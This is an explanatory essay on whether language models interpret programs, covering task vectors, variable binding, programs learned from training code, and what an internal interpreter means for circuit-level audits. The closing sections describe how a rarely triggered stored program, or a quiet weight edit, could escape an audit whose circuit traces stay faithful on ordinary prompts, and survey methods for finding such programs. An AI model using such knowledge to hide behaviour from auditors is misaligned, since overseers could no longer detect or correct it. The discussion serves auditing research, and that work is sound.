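With the vector, the model could find the right letter but not the right case. This problem was largely absent from the two tasks that the theory would exempt. With the vector, the model scored 98% on copying letters and 73% on antonyms, which may resemble a change of sign (it scored 83% on antonyms with the full prompt). The other two-way tasks are weaker evidence because the model also did poorly on several of them with the full prompt. On translation between English and French in both directions, it scored 54% with the full prompt and 35% with the vector.

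Task vectors also do badly when the output depends on the whole input in detail. On the Reverse task in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), Llama3.1-8B scored 48% with eight examples in the prompt, but 6% with either a task vector or a function vector. A function vector did better on Deduplicate, another of the paper's tasks, where it brought Qwen3-8B to 57%, compared with 77% for the full prompt.

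Xiong and colleagues' replacement for the vector starts from an exact identity. For any attention head,

u = w u′ + b

Here *u* is the head's output with the examples in the prompt, and *u*′ is what its output would be if none of its attention fell on them. *w* is the share of attention that falls outside the examples, and *b* is what the head copies from them. If 60% of a head's attention falls on the examples, *w* is 0.4. Xiong and colleagues averaged *w* and *b* over several inputs, for every head and every kind of position, and applied these averages to prompts without examples. This restored the score on Reverse to 52%. The averages are fixed, but *u*′ still depends on the current input, so the same adjustment has different effects on different inputs.

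The token positions that matter depend on the task. Capitalizing depends mostly on the fixed tokens of the prompt template. Reversing also depends on the input tokens, and removing duplicates depends heavily on the positions where the model writes its answer. A representation spread over so many heads and positions looks more like a new setting for much of the network than an instruction that some mechanism could fetch.

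### Binding names to values

Programs also need variables. To use "a = 3" later, a model has to record that *a* and 3 belong together. Researchers call this binding. A list of the symbols in the prompt is not enough, because "a = 3, b = 5" and "a = 5, b = 3" contain the same symbols.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts that place people in countries, such as Alice in France and Bob in Thailand. They argue that language models add one tag vector to both "Alice" and "France" and a different one to both "Bob" and "Thailand". The models then answer a question about Bob with the country that has the matching tag. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags on either the two people or the two countries, the models tended to give the wrong country. Swapping both pairs restored the right answers.

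A variable can also refer to another variable. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch on programs made only of assignments. Finding a variable's value could take up to four steps along a chain of assignments, and each program also contained irrelevant chains as distractors. The network first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured early assignments, and only later learned to follow the chains. Interventions indicated that it used the residual stream as addressable memory and attention heads to move information between positions.

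In outline, a mechanism of this kind could work through "a = 3, b = a, b = ?" as follows:

1. Attention heads in an early layer label the right side of each assignment with the name on its left. The 3 gets the label *a*, and the second *a* gets the label *b*.
2. At the second *a*, a head in a later layer searches for the label *a*, finds the 3 and copies it. This position now holds the value of *b*.
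3. At the final *b*, a head in a still later layer searches for the label *b* and copies the 3 stored there.

An experimenter could test this account by replacing the 3 copied in step 2 with a 5. The answer for *b* should then become 5, while the answer for *a* should stay 3. Each further link in the chain needs another lookup in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how long a chain the network can follow this way.

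A list of assignments is a program, and this network can follow new lists without changing its weights, so it is an interpreter. However, the only operation in the language it interprets is copying a value, and it learned only from programs in that language.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for comparable steps in models trained on ordinary text, including Llama 3 70B. Their prompts show a pattern such as ABA in arbitrary tokens, as in "cup tree cup, sun dog sun, pen fox". They describe three groups of attention heads. Heads in early layers represent each token by its role, A or B. Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of roles, like induction heads that work on A and B instead of on words. Heads in later layers retrieve the word that fills the predicted role, which here is "pen". The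 models are doing somewhat more than recalling a familiar task, because the rule comes from the prompt and applies to words that have never appeared in that pattern before.

### Values that many operations can read

If a model stores values in a common format, changing one stored value should affect every operation that uses it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in the vocabulary, they computed the activation direction that most directly makes the model produce that token, now or later, on average over many texts. They could then swap the direction for "France" with the one for "China" without changing the rest of the activation.

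They applied the same exchange to prompts that asked for the capital of France, its language and its continent, and the model answered correctly for China each time. Across sixteen such functions of countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 exchanges made the expected answer most likely, and 101 did at double strength. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the method may miss some of the places where the model keeps its values.

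The model also uses such directions to represent intermediate results that it never writes out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider", and replacing that representation with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Such replacements succeeded on 70% of 50 similar prompts. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", Claude Opus 4.5 represents 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

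All of these exchanges alter the data, but another experiment comes closer to altering an instruction. The prompt lists past choices, the last of which is A, states that the last outcome made the model happy or sad, and instructs the model to repeat or switch its choice accordingly. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the directions for repeating and switching, the model's choice flipped in both versions of the prompt. The same kind of intervention can therefore change which operation the model applies, at least when the prompt names both options.

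Much of the model's processing does not use this shared storage. After the model read a Spanish passage, researchers replaced Spanish with French in this storage. When asked to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, excluding those for likely next words. Doing this across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected tasks like classifying sentiment. These results are consistent with a model that has dedicated circuits for routine work and a more flexible mechanism for the rest.

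### An explicit account with production rules

None of these experiments follows a computation all the way from the prompt to the answer. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, built a system by hand in which this is possible. Its task is to pick up a template from one example and fill it with new material. For instance, the prompt pairs "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then gives "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The right continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The template is

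x was V by y → V (y, x)

where *x*, *V* and *y* are variables. In the example, *x* is "the program". In the new sentence, it is "my big dog". Smolensky and colleagues also use templates of random symbols, so that knowledge of English or logic can't supply the answer.

They wrote the procedure in PSL, a language they designed, whose programs consist of production rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and when the contents of a shared workspace meet the condition, the action changes the workspace. A rule for this task might be "if the next item in the template is *y*, write the phrase stored under *y*". Each rule has to be simple enough for a transformer to carry out, so conditions can only check whether a variable has a given value, and actions can only write values. One part of the program parses the prompt and another generates the answer. A compiler translates PSL into a lower-level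 language based on queries, keys and values, and then into the weights of a modified transformer that uses only attention.

The rules are fixed in the weights, but the template comes from the prompt. A different example produces a different template, which the same rules carry out. By the definition used here, the network is an interpreter and the templates are its programs. It can also do much more than fill in templates, since Smolensky and colleagues show that PSL is Turing-complete.

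They offer the system as a source of precise hypotheses about trained models and do not claim that language models work this way. The steps that Yang, Campbell and colleagues describe are broadly similar, because they also separate a pattern of variables from the words that fill them. But this similarity doesn't show that the language model has anything like production rules.

### Selecting a function or running a program

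A task vector might work like a number on a restaurant menu. The number selects a dish but contains no recipe, and it can't produce a dish the kitchen doesn't know how to make. Most of the results on task vectors fit this picture. The models could easily have learned translation, antonyms and capital cities in training, so inserting a vector may only select one of these abilities. Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references, which programmers use to call a function without spelling out its steps.

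A new combination of steps would be harder to explain as selection. Todd and colleagues tried to make one by arithmetic. They had vectors for three tasks on lists of words, which were to copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item. They combined them as

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the combined vector should make the model answer "Paris". They tested this and similar combinations on GPT-J:

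| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Vector extracted from examples | Combined vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalized first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capital city | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| French translation | 45% | 16% | 6% |

In the first two rows, the combined vector worked better than examples of the task itself. This is good evidence that the model represents the choice of an item separately from what it does to the item, and that it can recombine the two. The other rows show that such combinations often fail.

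Even a perfect score wouldn't explain how a model represents the order of instructions, because vectors have the same sum in any order. If each of the toy machine's instructions had one fixed vector, "double, add one" and "add one, double" would have the same sum, although they compute different things. To store a program as a sum, a model would have to mark each vector with its position in the program, much as the tags in Feng and Steinhardt's account mark which country belongs to which person. Choosing a list item and then transforming it doesn't raise this problem, since those steps only make sense in one order.

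The evidence for ordered steps comes from other experiments. Claude Opus 4.5 computes 21, 42 and 49 in the right order, but it could have learned to handle expressions of that form as a unit. The network that follows chains of assignments runs new sequences, but with only one operation. Applying the swap test to a single instruction in an unfamiliar list of operations would give stronger evidence that a language model runs programs, but this was not done in any of these studies.

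## Programs taught through training text and run later

In most of the studies so far, the prompt contained the program, or at least examples of what it does. A model that runs programs it has learned would have to store them in its weights, as with the made-up word "blip" in the first section, which always means "double, then add one". Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, tested whether language models can do this. They trained models on a program's source code without showing them the program running, then gave them only its name and an input and asked for the output.

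One of their programs is called Blaankle:

```
def Blaankle(x):
    t0 = x + x
    t1 = 1 * abs(t0)
    return t1
```

Given −7, Blaankle doubles it to −14 and drops the minus sign, returning 14. Training on this text rewards a model for predicting the next piece of code, but never for answering 14.

### Two training orders

Cook and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models, which means that they trained them further on a small, specialized dataset. They divided the programs into two groups. For the demonstrated programs, the models trained on the source code and on worked problems with answers. For the code-only programs, they trained on nothing but the source code. The two curricula present this material in different orders:

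| Curriculum | First stage | Second stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive | code and worked problems for the demonstrated programs | code for the code-only programs |
| Retroactive | code for all the programs | problems for the demonstrated programs |

Both curricula end with a test on the code-only programs. In the proactive curriculum, the model practises running code before it reads the new programs, and the retroactive curriculum reverses this order. The second stage of the retroactive curriculum uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

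Most experiments used random arithmetic programs with loops and conditions, whose inputs were whole numbers from −50 to 49. In the main experiment with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, each group had 100 programs. Each code-only program appeared 30 times with identical code, and varying the wording around it was essential.

### How well the models ran the programs

Cook and colleagues found that the Llama models could run some of the random arithmetic programs they had never seen demonstrated, and that larger models did better. The name "Blaankle" gives no hint of what the program does, so the models must have learned that from the code. According to *Programming by Backprop*, one piece of source code could replace up to 100 examples of the program being run. Models still ran programs more reliably when the code was in the prompt.

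The models were more accurate when they wrote out a chain of thought, but the larger ones could also answer some problems correctly without one. The smallest Llama model could answer almost none that way. As programs got longer, the other two lost accuracy faster when they had to answer directly than when they wrote out the steps.

The retroactive curriculum mostly failed when the second stage used ordinary fine-tuning on worked solutions instead of reinforcement learning. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way did worse than the 1-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning.

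Cook and colleagues also described the same programs in English instead of code, with text such as "A Blaankle is a process that takes an input value, doubles it ..." The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned much less from these descriptions than from code, though they worked better in larger models. Perhaps code is easier to store in a usable form, or perhaps these models' original training included so much code that they are better at using it.

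The ability to run code also transferred between kinds of program. Cook and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to run solutions to programming puzzles, then trained it on the code for three invented ciphers. One cipher converts each letter of a key word to a number, then shifts the matching letter of the message forward by that number if the number is even and backward if it is odd. GPT-4o could not use the ciphers before this training, but afterward it encrypted text with reasonable accuracy.

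For comparison, GPT-4o was trained on worked examples of encryption, most with shifts close to 13, because a shift of 13 is especially common in real text. This training led to higher accuracy on the common shifts, while training on code led to more even accuracy across all shifts.

In further experiments, the method worked on context-free grammars as well as Python. These grammars are sets of rules for generating strings. For example, the rules "S becomes ab" and "S becomes aSb" generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Models could learn a grammar from its rules and then generate text that followed it, and the curricula again worked better than mixing all the training data together.

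The models did worse on code-only programs that called two others in succession, which required recalling three definitions and passing the result of one program to the next. The Llama models sometimes managed this with a chain of thought but failed without one. GPT-4o sometimes succeeded even when it answered directly, although Cook and colleagues could not rule out hidden computation, because they could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

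### Partial evaluation

These results could come from two quite different mechanisms. A concept from computer science, partial evaluation, helps to distinguish them. Partial evaluation means running as much of a program as possible when only some of its inputs are known. Here is an interpreter for the toy machine that adds, doubles and negates:

```
def run(program, x):
    for step in program:
        if step == "add one": x = (x + 1) % 8
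        if step == "double":  x = (2 * x) % 8
        if step == "negate":  x = (-x) % 8
    return x
```

Suppose the program is always "double, add one", but *x* is still unknown. A partial evaluator can work through the loop in advance and settle every "if", which leaves this:

```
def blip(x):
    x = (2 * x) % 8
    x = (x + 1) % 8
    return x
```

The new function gives the same answers as the interpreter running that program, but it no longer contains a list of instructions. Specializing an interpreter to one program produces a compiled version of that program. In the first section's notation, the partial evaluator turns U(p, x) into U_p(x), which can only run *p*.

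On one reading of the experiments, training on Blaankle's code updates the weights to build a new fixed circuit that doubles a number and drops its sign. On the other reading, the updates store only a description of Blaankle. When the name appears in a prompt, the model recalls the description, and a general mechanism carries it out. The model is an interpreter of learned programs only if the second reading is correct.

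### What the behaviour suggests

For a code-only program, training rewards the model only for predicting the code. This directly encourages storing the text rather than building a circuit that computes the output, though a compiled circuit could still form as a side effect. For the demonstrated programs, the model has to use the same name to predict both code and answers, and it might learn to represent new names in a way that helps with both.

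The retroactive curriculum is stronger evidence. Its second stage contains nothing about the code-only programs, so it cannot compile their code, yet it makes the model better at running them. One explanation is that the first stage had already built circuits for these programs, before the fine-tuning had included any examples of programs running, and reinforcement learning only made them accessible. The other, simpler explanation is that the first stage stored the code and the second stage improved a general way of running it. But these models wrote out their steps, so the result is weak evidence about answers given without written steps.

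Either a compiled circuit or an interpreter could produce direct answers for short programs. A compiled circuit wouldn't need layers to look up the code, but an interpreter with a few spare layers could also run a short program in one pass. Longer programs would be harder for both. The even accuracy across cipher shifts doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms, because a compiled cipher would also work for every shift.

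### Evidence from learned facts

Out-of-context reasoning means acting on information that appeared in training but not in the prompt. In an early example, a model was trained on statements that a fictional chatbot named Pangolin speaks German. When a prompt asked the model to act as Pangolin, it replied in German. Running Blaankle from its name is the same kind of ability applied to a procedure.

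Researchers have studied the mechanism inside models for facts, which are a simpler case than programs. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo-7b on statements such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Fine-tuning stored the fact mainly through weight changes in early and middle-layer MLPs, which recalled the city at the tokens of the name. Later components, which already associated Tokyo with Japanese before fine-tuning, turned the recalled city into a language.

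The location of the fact mattered. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned either the first 24 layers or the last 8 and kept the others fixed. The table gives the average rank of the correct conclusion among the possible answers, where 0 is best and a model that has not learned the facts scores over 9:

| Layers fine-tuned | New fact needed first (John Doe → Tokyo → Japanese) | New fact needed second (temple → Tokyo → its mayor, John Doe) |
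| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The model could recite the new facts perfectly in all four cases. But a fact stored in the last layers becomes available too late in the forward pass for other components to use it. If programs work the same way, a model could recite Blaankle's code without being able to run it directly. Writing the code out would solve this, because the text would then pass through all the layers again.

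The comparison may also explain why composition is so hard. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts in separate documents. For example, one document said that Russ is married to Hay, and another said that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Without written steps, the models named the birthplace of Russ's spouse no more often than chance, although they knew both facts. They could, however, combine a new fact with one from their original training. Running Blaankle requires one new lookup, from the name to the code, followed by familiar arithmetic. Running a composite program requires several new lookups in a row, which the Llama models could not do without written steps. GPT-4o partly succeeded, which is surprising because it also failed Balesni and colleagues' test.

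Facts are only a rough guide to programs, however, because running a program requires choosing and ordering operations, while going from Tokyo to Japanese takes a single association.

Functions learned from examples are a closer comparison. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models trained on inputs and outputs of a function such as 3*x* + 2, labeled with a random codename. The models can then describe the function in words or code. They found that adding one learned vector at the codename's tokens was enough to produce this ability in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The other weights stayed the same, so the model's existing machinery must have interpreted the vector.

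This supports a version of the recall reading in which the model recalls a vector instead of lines of code. It is also consistent with selection, because the model may already have had a representation of 3*x* + 2, though selection is a less likely explanation for a long random program. The vectors that Wang, Engels and colleagues obtained for the same function in different training runs were not very similar, so a program may have no single internal representation for researchers to look for.

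### What written steps can hide

When a model writes a chain of thought, it can write out code it has memorized. The program is then in the context, and running it is the same kind of task that the MicroPy transformer learned. So success with written steps may require only memorized text and the ability to follow code in a prompt. That would still meet the definition of an interpreter running a learned program, but the program would pass from memory to the interpreter through text that anyone can read.

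The written steps influence the answer. In one experiment in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a model given reasoning that contained mistakes reproduced the resulting wrong answer on all ten problems. But this doesn't show where the steps come from. For Blaankle, a model might write "−7 doubled is −14, and the absolute value is 14". It could have recalled the two lines of code and followed them, or a compiled circuit could have produced the whole sentence, including the intermediate value, in the style of the worked solutions from training. The model might also run several lines internally between written steps.

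A model may therefore be using the code even if its chain of thought never mentions it, and it may be able to recite the code without being able to run it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which a model can generalize from, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. The ease with which a simple linear readout could extract a fact before fine-tuning predicted generalization better than the model's recall of the fact did.

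### A measurement that could decide

Cook and colleagues measured only the models' answers, and no later study seems to have looked inside a model for the mechanism. A method used to study learned facts could be adapted for this. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films, then ran each model with its fine-tuned weights at some tokens and its original weights at others. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none.

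The same experiment could be run on programs using two sets of weights from the proactive curriculum, one from before training on Blaankle's code and one from after. For the prompt "Blaankle of −7", the experimenter would use the newer weights only at the tokens of "Blaankle" and the older ones everywhere else. Because a language model processes text from left to right, the activations at the name cannot depend on the −7 that follows. If the model still answered 14, those activations would have to carry a description of the program, and a mechanism that existed before the model learned Blaankle would have to apply it to the input.

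Failure would be less informative, because the model might need the newer weights at the last token either to recall the code there, as Nief and colleagues found for some facts, or to run a compiled circuit located there.

If the first experiment worked, the experimenter would next swap a single instruction, replacing the part of the representation that stands for doubling with one that stands for "add 3". An interpreter should then turn −7 into −4 and answer 4, whereas a circuit compiled for Blaankle would have no instruction to replace.

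Two studies from late 2026 suggest that such experiments are becoming feasible. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) let models read a description of a program and then blocked their access to it, so they had to write the code from their internal state. Interventions on this state could separately change what the program did, its language, and whether it used recursion or a loop. But the study did not test whether the models could also run the programs from the same state.

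*Latent Assembly* (2026) raises a problem for any swap test. A model may be able to execute a state that researchers insert even if it never uses such a state itself. The study therefore compares natural states with artificial decoys. For Blaankle, experimenters would likewise have to show that, when the model answers normally, it produces and uses the representation they swap.

### Learning from text and learning from a prompt

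The gap between code in the prompt and code in the weights also appears with other kinds of information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on sentences that gave a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, the model almost never produced the name when given the description. With the same sentences in its prompt, it nearly always did.

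They also tested an invented procedure, a distorted form of differentiation from calculus. Under its rules, 5^x becomes x^5, sin becomes "meep", and a product follows a rule of its own, so that

5^x · sin(x) → sin(x) · 5^x + x^5 · meep(x)

The model learned from examples and then had to handle combinations of expressions missing from those examples. Learning from the prompt worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Lampinen and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They scored answers by how closely the text matched the correct answer, so a nearly correct answer also earned credit.

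In-context learning does not always generalize better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on formal languages. Fine-tuning did better on new strings like those in training, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind.

*Latent learning* (2025) suggests an explanation for the cases where fine-tuning does worse. Knowledge stored in a model's weights may stay tied to the task and format in which the model learned it, but the model can use that knowledge in other ways when the original training example is back in its context. On this account, training on Blaankle's code mainly teaches the model to write that code. The worked problems for other programs teach it a second way to use such code, and a chain of thought can bring the code back into the context.

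### Instructions in training data

*Programming by Backprop* warns in its abstract that these results matter for data curation and safety. If models can learn a procedure from a written description alone, removing every demonstration of a harmful procedure from the training data would not be enough to keep a model from learning it. The retroactive results also mean that a model may be unable to carry out an instruction when developers first test it, then gain the ability from later training on unrelated programs.

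For now, such learning is unreliable, especially from ordinary English, and selective in ways that are hard to predict, though it improves with model size. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was easier to train to behave like a chatbot after it had been trained on descriptions of that chatbot's behaviour, but the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant effect. Models can also draw conclusions that nobody intended. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the mechanism that lets models infer real consequences of new facts also makes them link things that merely appeared together in training. A developer who checks training data for instructions would therefore also have to test what the model learned from them.

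## What an interpreter would mean for circuit-level audits

Developers cannot test a model on every prompt, so an audit based only on its answers could miss a program that the model rarely runs. Examining circuits might help, because an auditor who understands a circuit can predict what it will do on untested prompts. This works best when every circuit computes one fixed function. If some circuits form an interpreter, their output also depends on the program they receive, so the auditor has to find that program as well.

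### How an audit traces a circuit

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, distinguishes auditing a model before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. In a circuit-level audit, the auditor chooses a behaviour, finds the components responsible, tests them by causal intervention and, most ambitiously, infers what the model would do on other inputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs".

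Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made circuits much easier to find by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers this way on Python code. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so its role is easier to trace.

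Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything else in the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

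Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict failures. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares this average with a threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nested list has two opening brackets in ten tokens, for an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one, for an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of only 0.05, so the model should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full model. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made it too.

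Auditors would like to do this for dangerous behaviour, but the method is still far from that. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so the team does not expect them to match the strongest models. To study existing models, the team has begun training sparse models alongside maps that translate between the sparse model's activations and an ordinary model's. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

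The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, and a later head uses the name to look up the value. An auditor who understands these two heads knows how the model retrieves a value, but also has to read the prompt to know which value it will retrieve. If a program is stored in the weights, the prompt may contain only a name.

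### A program that ordinary prompts never run

The toy machine from the first section adds one, doubles or negates the numbers 0 to 7. Suppose that a network for this machine also stores a table of named programs in its weights:

| Name | Stored program | Output for 3 | How often prompts use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blip | double, add one | 7 | often |
| dorp | add one, double | 0 | often |
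| fen | negate, add one | 6 | often |
| zeel | double, double | 4 | once in a million prompts |

An early MLP has a few neurons for each program name, and these neurons write that program's instructions into the residual stream. An attention head fetches the next instruction, and a later MLP applies it.

An auditor traces the network on 10,000 ordinary prompts, with only about a 1% chance that any of them includes "zeel". The auditor finds the fetching head, the three operations, and the neurons for blip, dorp and fen. The neurons for zeel are inactive on all these prompts, so fixing them at their average changes nothing, and the auditor prunes them. The remaining circuit gives the right answer on all these prompts.

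The opposite test can also reassure an auditor without showing which programs the network contains. Knocking out either the fetching head or the MLP that applies the instructions breaks every program, so the auditor correctly concludes that the network needs both parts for everything it does.

Now suppose someone changes a few weights so that zeel means "double, negate". For an input of 3, the output changes from 4 to 2. The fetching head, the operations and the answers to every ordinary prompt do not change. Repeating the audit would produce the same circuit diagram.

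The definition of faithfulness in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes this limit explicit. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's on a given distribution of inputs. The auditor's explanation is therefore perfectly faithful on ordinary prompts, even though it leaves out zeel.

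Rare behaviour is a problem for circuit-level audits with or without an interpreter, because a fixed circuit for zeel would also be inactive on ordinary prompts. But a fixed circuit would need its own components to double the number twice, and an auditor who tried to account for every part of the network would find those components and have to explain them. With an interpreter, the auditor would have only a table entry left to explain, because the components that do the doubling would already have an innocent explanation.

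If a network contains an interpreter, failing to find a circuit for a task is also weaker evidence that the network can't do the task. The toy network has no circuit that multiplies by four, but it can still do so by running "double, double", which uses a doubling circuit the auditor has already examined.

Nobody has shown that a language model stores programs in its weights this way, since the models that Cook and colleagues trained might have compiled each program into a circuit instead. If real models mostly use dedicated circuits, the toy example applies only to the behaviour they produce by interpreting stored programs.

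### What computability theory adds

No algorithm can determine for an auditor, for every possible stored program, whether the program ever does something forbidden. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that this limit applies to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a test could tell whether any program ever outputs a particular forbidden word, it could also determine whether any program P stops. We could write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then outputs the forbidden word. The new program would output the word only if P stops, so testing it would reveal whether P stops, which contradicts Turing's result.

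The theorem does not strictly apply to a real network, because its numbers have limited precision and its context has a maximum length. Such a network has a finite number of possible states, so every run must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop. An auditor could therefore, in principle, check every input. The toy network, with four names and eight numbers, would need 32 runs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, which allows about 10^4,814 full-length prompts. Some networks can be checked without trying every input, but nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them.

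Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program an unrestricted interpreter could run, but it doesn't prevent anyone from understanding a particular program. For example, we can prove that the original zeel never outputs a 3, because it multiplies its input by four and multiples of four can only wrap round to 0 or 4.

### Reading only the programs that are there

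A trained network contains a particular set of programs, so an auditor may only need to read those, rather than judge every possible program. In the toy network, reading the table takes less time than tracing circuits on 10,000 prompts, and the rare entry is no harder to read than the common ones.

An interpreter could even make auditing easier. Gao and colleagues needed about a day for each of their simple circuits. At that rate, 1,000 separate circuits would take one person about four working years. If a model instead ran 1,000 short programs on one interpreter, auditors could study the interpreter once to learn its language, then read the programs. People already inspect ordinary software this way, without reanalysing the Python interpreter for every script.

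This argument is sound for the toy network, where the table is easy to find and its instructions are plain words. In a language model, an instruction might be a direction in the activations with no obvious meaning. Wang, Engels and colleagues obtained quite different vectors for the same function from different training runs, so auditors might have to work out what the instructions mean separately for every model.

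The table may also be incomplete. A network like the MicroPy transformer runs programs from its prompt, so reading its weights would not reveal what it will be asked to run later. One stored program might be "follow the instructions in the next document", which would be easy to read, but its effect would depend entirely on the document. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a related problem for AI systems, which combine a model with tools, memory or other models. A feature inside the model may be only a pointer to a process elsewhere in the system, and their definition of mechanistic interpretability covers only the model. An auditor of such a system would also need to inspect the files and messages that the model can read.

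### Methods for finding a stored program

Most circuit methods start from a behaviour auditors have already seen. To find an unknown program, auditors need methods that target the program itself.

#### Swapping representations

An auditor who has found a suspicious internal representation can insert it into a harmless run to see what it does. Suppose the auditor gives the toy network the prompts "blip 0" to "blip 7" but replaces the internal instructions for blip with those for the original zeel. The outputs are 0, 4, 0, 4 and so on, which shows that zeel multiplies by four. Researchers have already used task vectors to transfer simple tasks between prompts in this way, though a task vector may only select a circuit that the model already has.

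But the auditor first has to obtain the representation, and ordinary prompts never produce the one for zeel. If the trigger is a single token, the auditor can try the whole vocabulary, which means 50,257 short prompts for GPT-2. If the trigger is a combination of circumstances, there may be too many combinations to try.

#### Comparing a model before and after training

If the auditor has a copy of the toy network from before someone changed zeel, subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only the edited entry, so the auditor can find the change even though no prompt has triggered it. The auditor still has to know the interpreter's language to understand the change.

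Fine-tuning a language model usually changes many weights, so comparing the model before and after is less tidy, but it can still be informative. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Minder and colleagues had one language model compare another's activations before and after fine-tuning. The first model identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than it could by prompting. But fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes a small and fairly interpretable part of a model's representations, and a behaviour that develops more gradually might be harder to see. If the model learned the program in its original training, there is also no earlier version to compare it with.

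The timing of a comparison also matters. In the retroactive curriculum Cook and colleagues used, models read the code before they practised running any. An auditor who compared the models before and after this practice might find a better way of running programs but no new program.

#### Decompiling

Recovering code from the weights would be ideal if the code included the table. Huang and colleagues' full translation of a network would contain every stored program, but it can be far too long to read. Their pruning shortens it by keeping only what affects the output on a sample of inputs. If "zeel" is not in the sample, pruning removes its table entry. To keep rare programs, a decompiler would need to simplify the network without relying on sampled behaviour.

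#### Models that describe activations or weights

Auditors can also interpret a network with a language model, such as an activation oracle, which is trained to answer questions about activations. It can only describe activations that some prompt has produced, so it might miss zeel for the same reason a circuit trace might. A model that reads weights does not have this limitation, because the table is in the weights whether or not anyone calls zeel.

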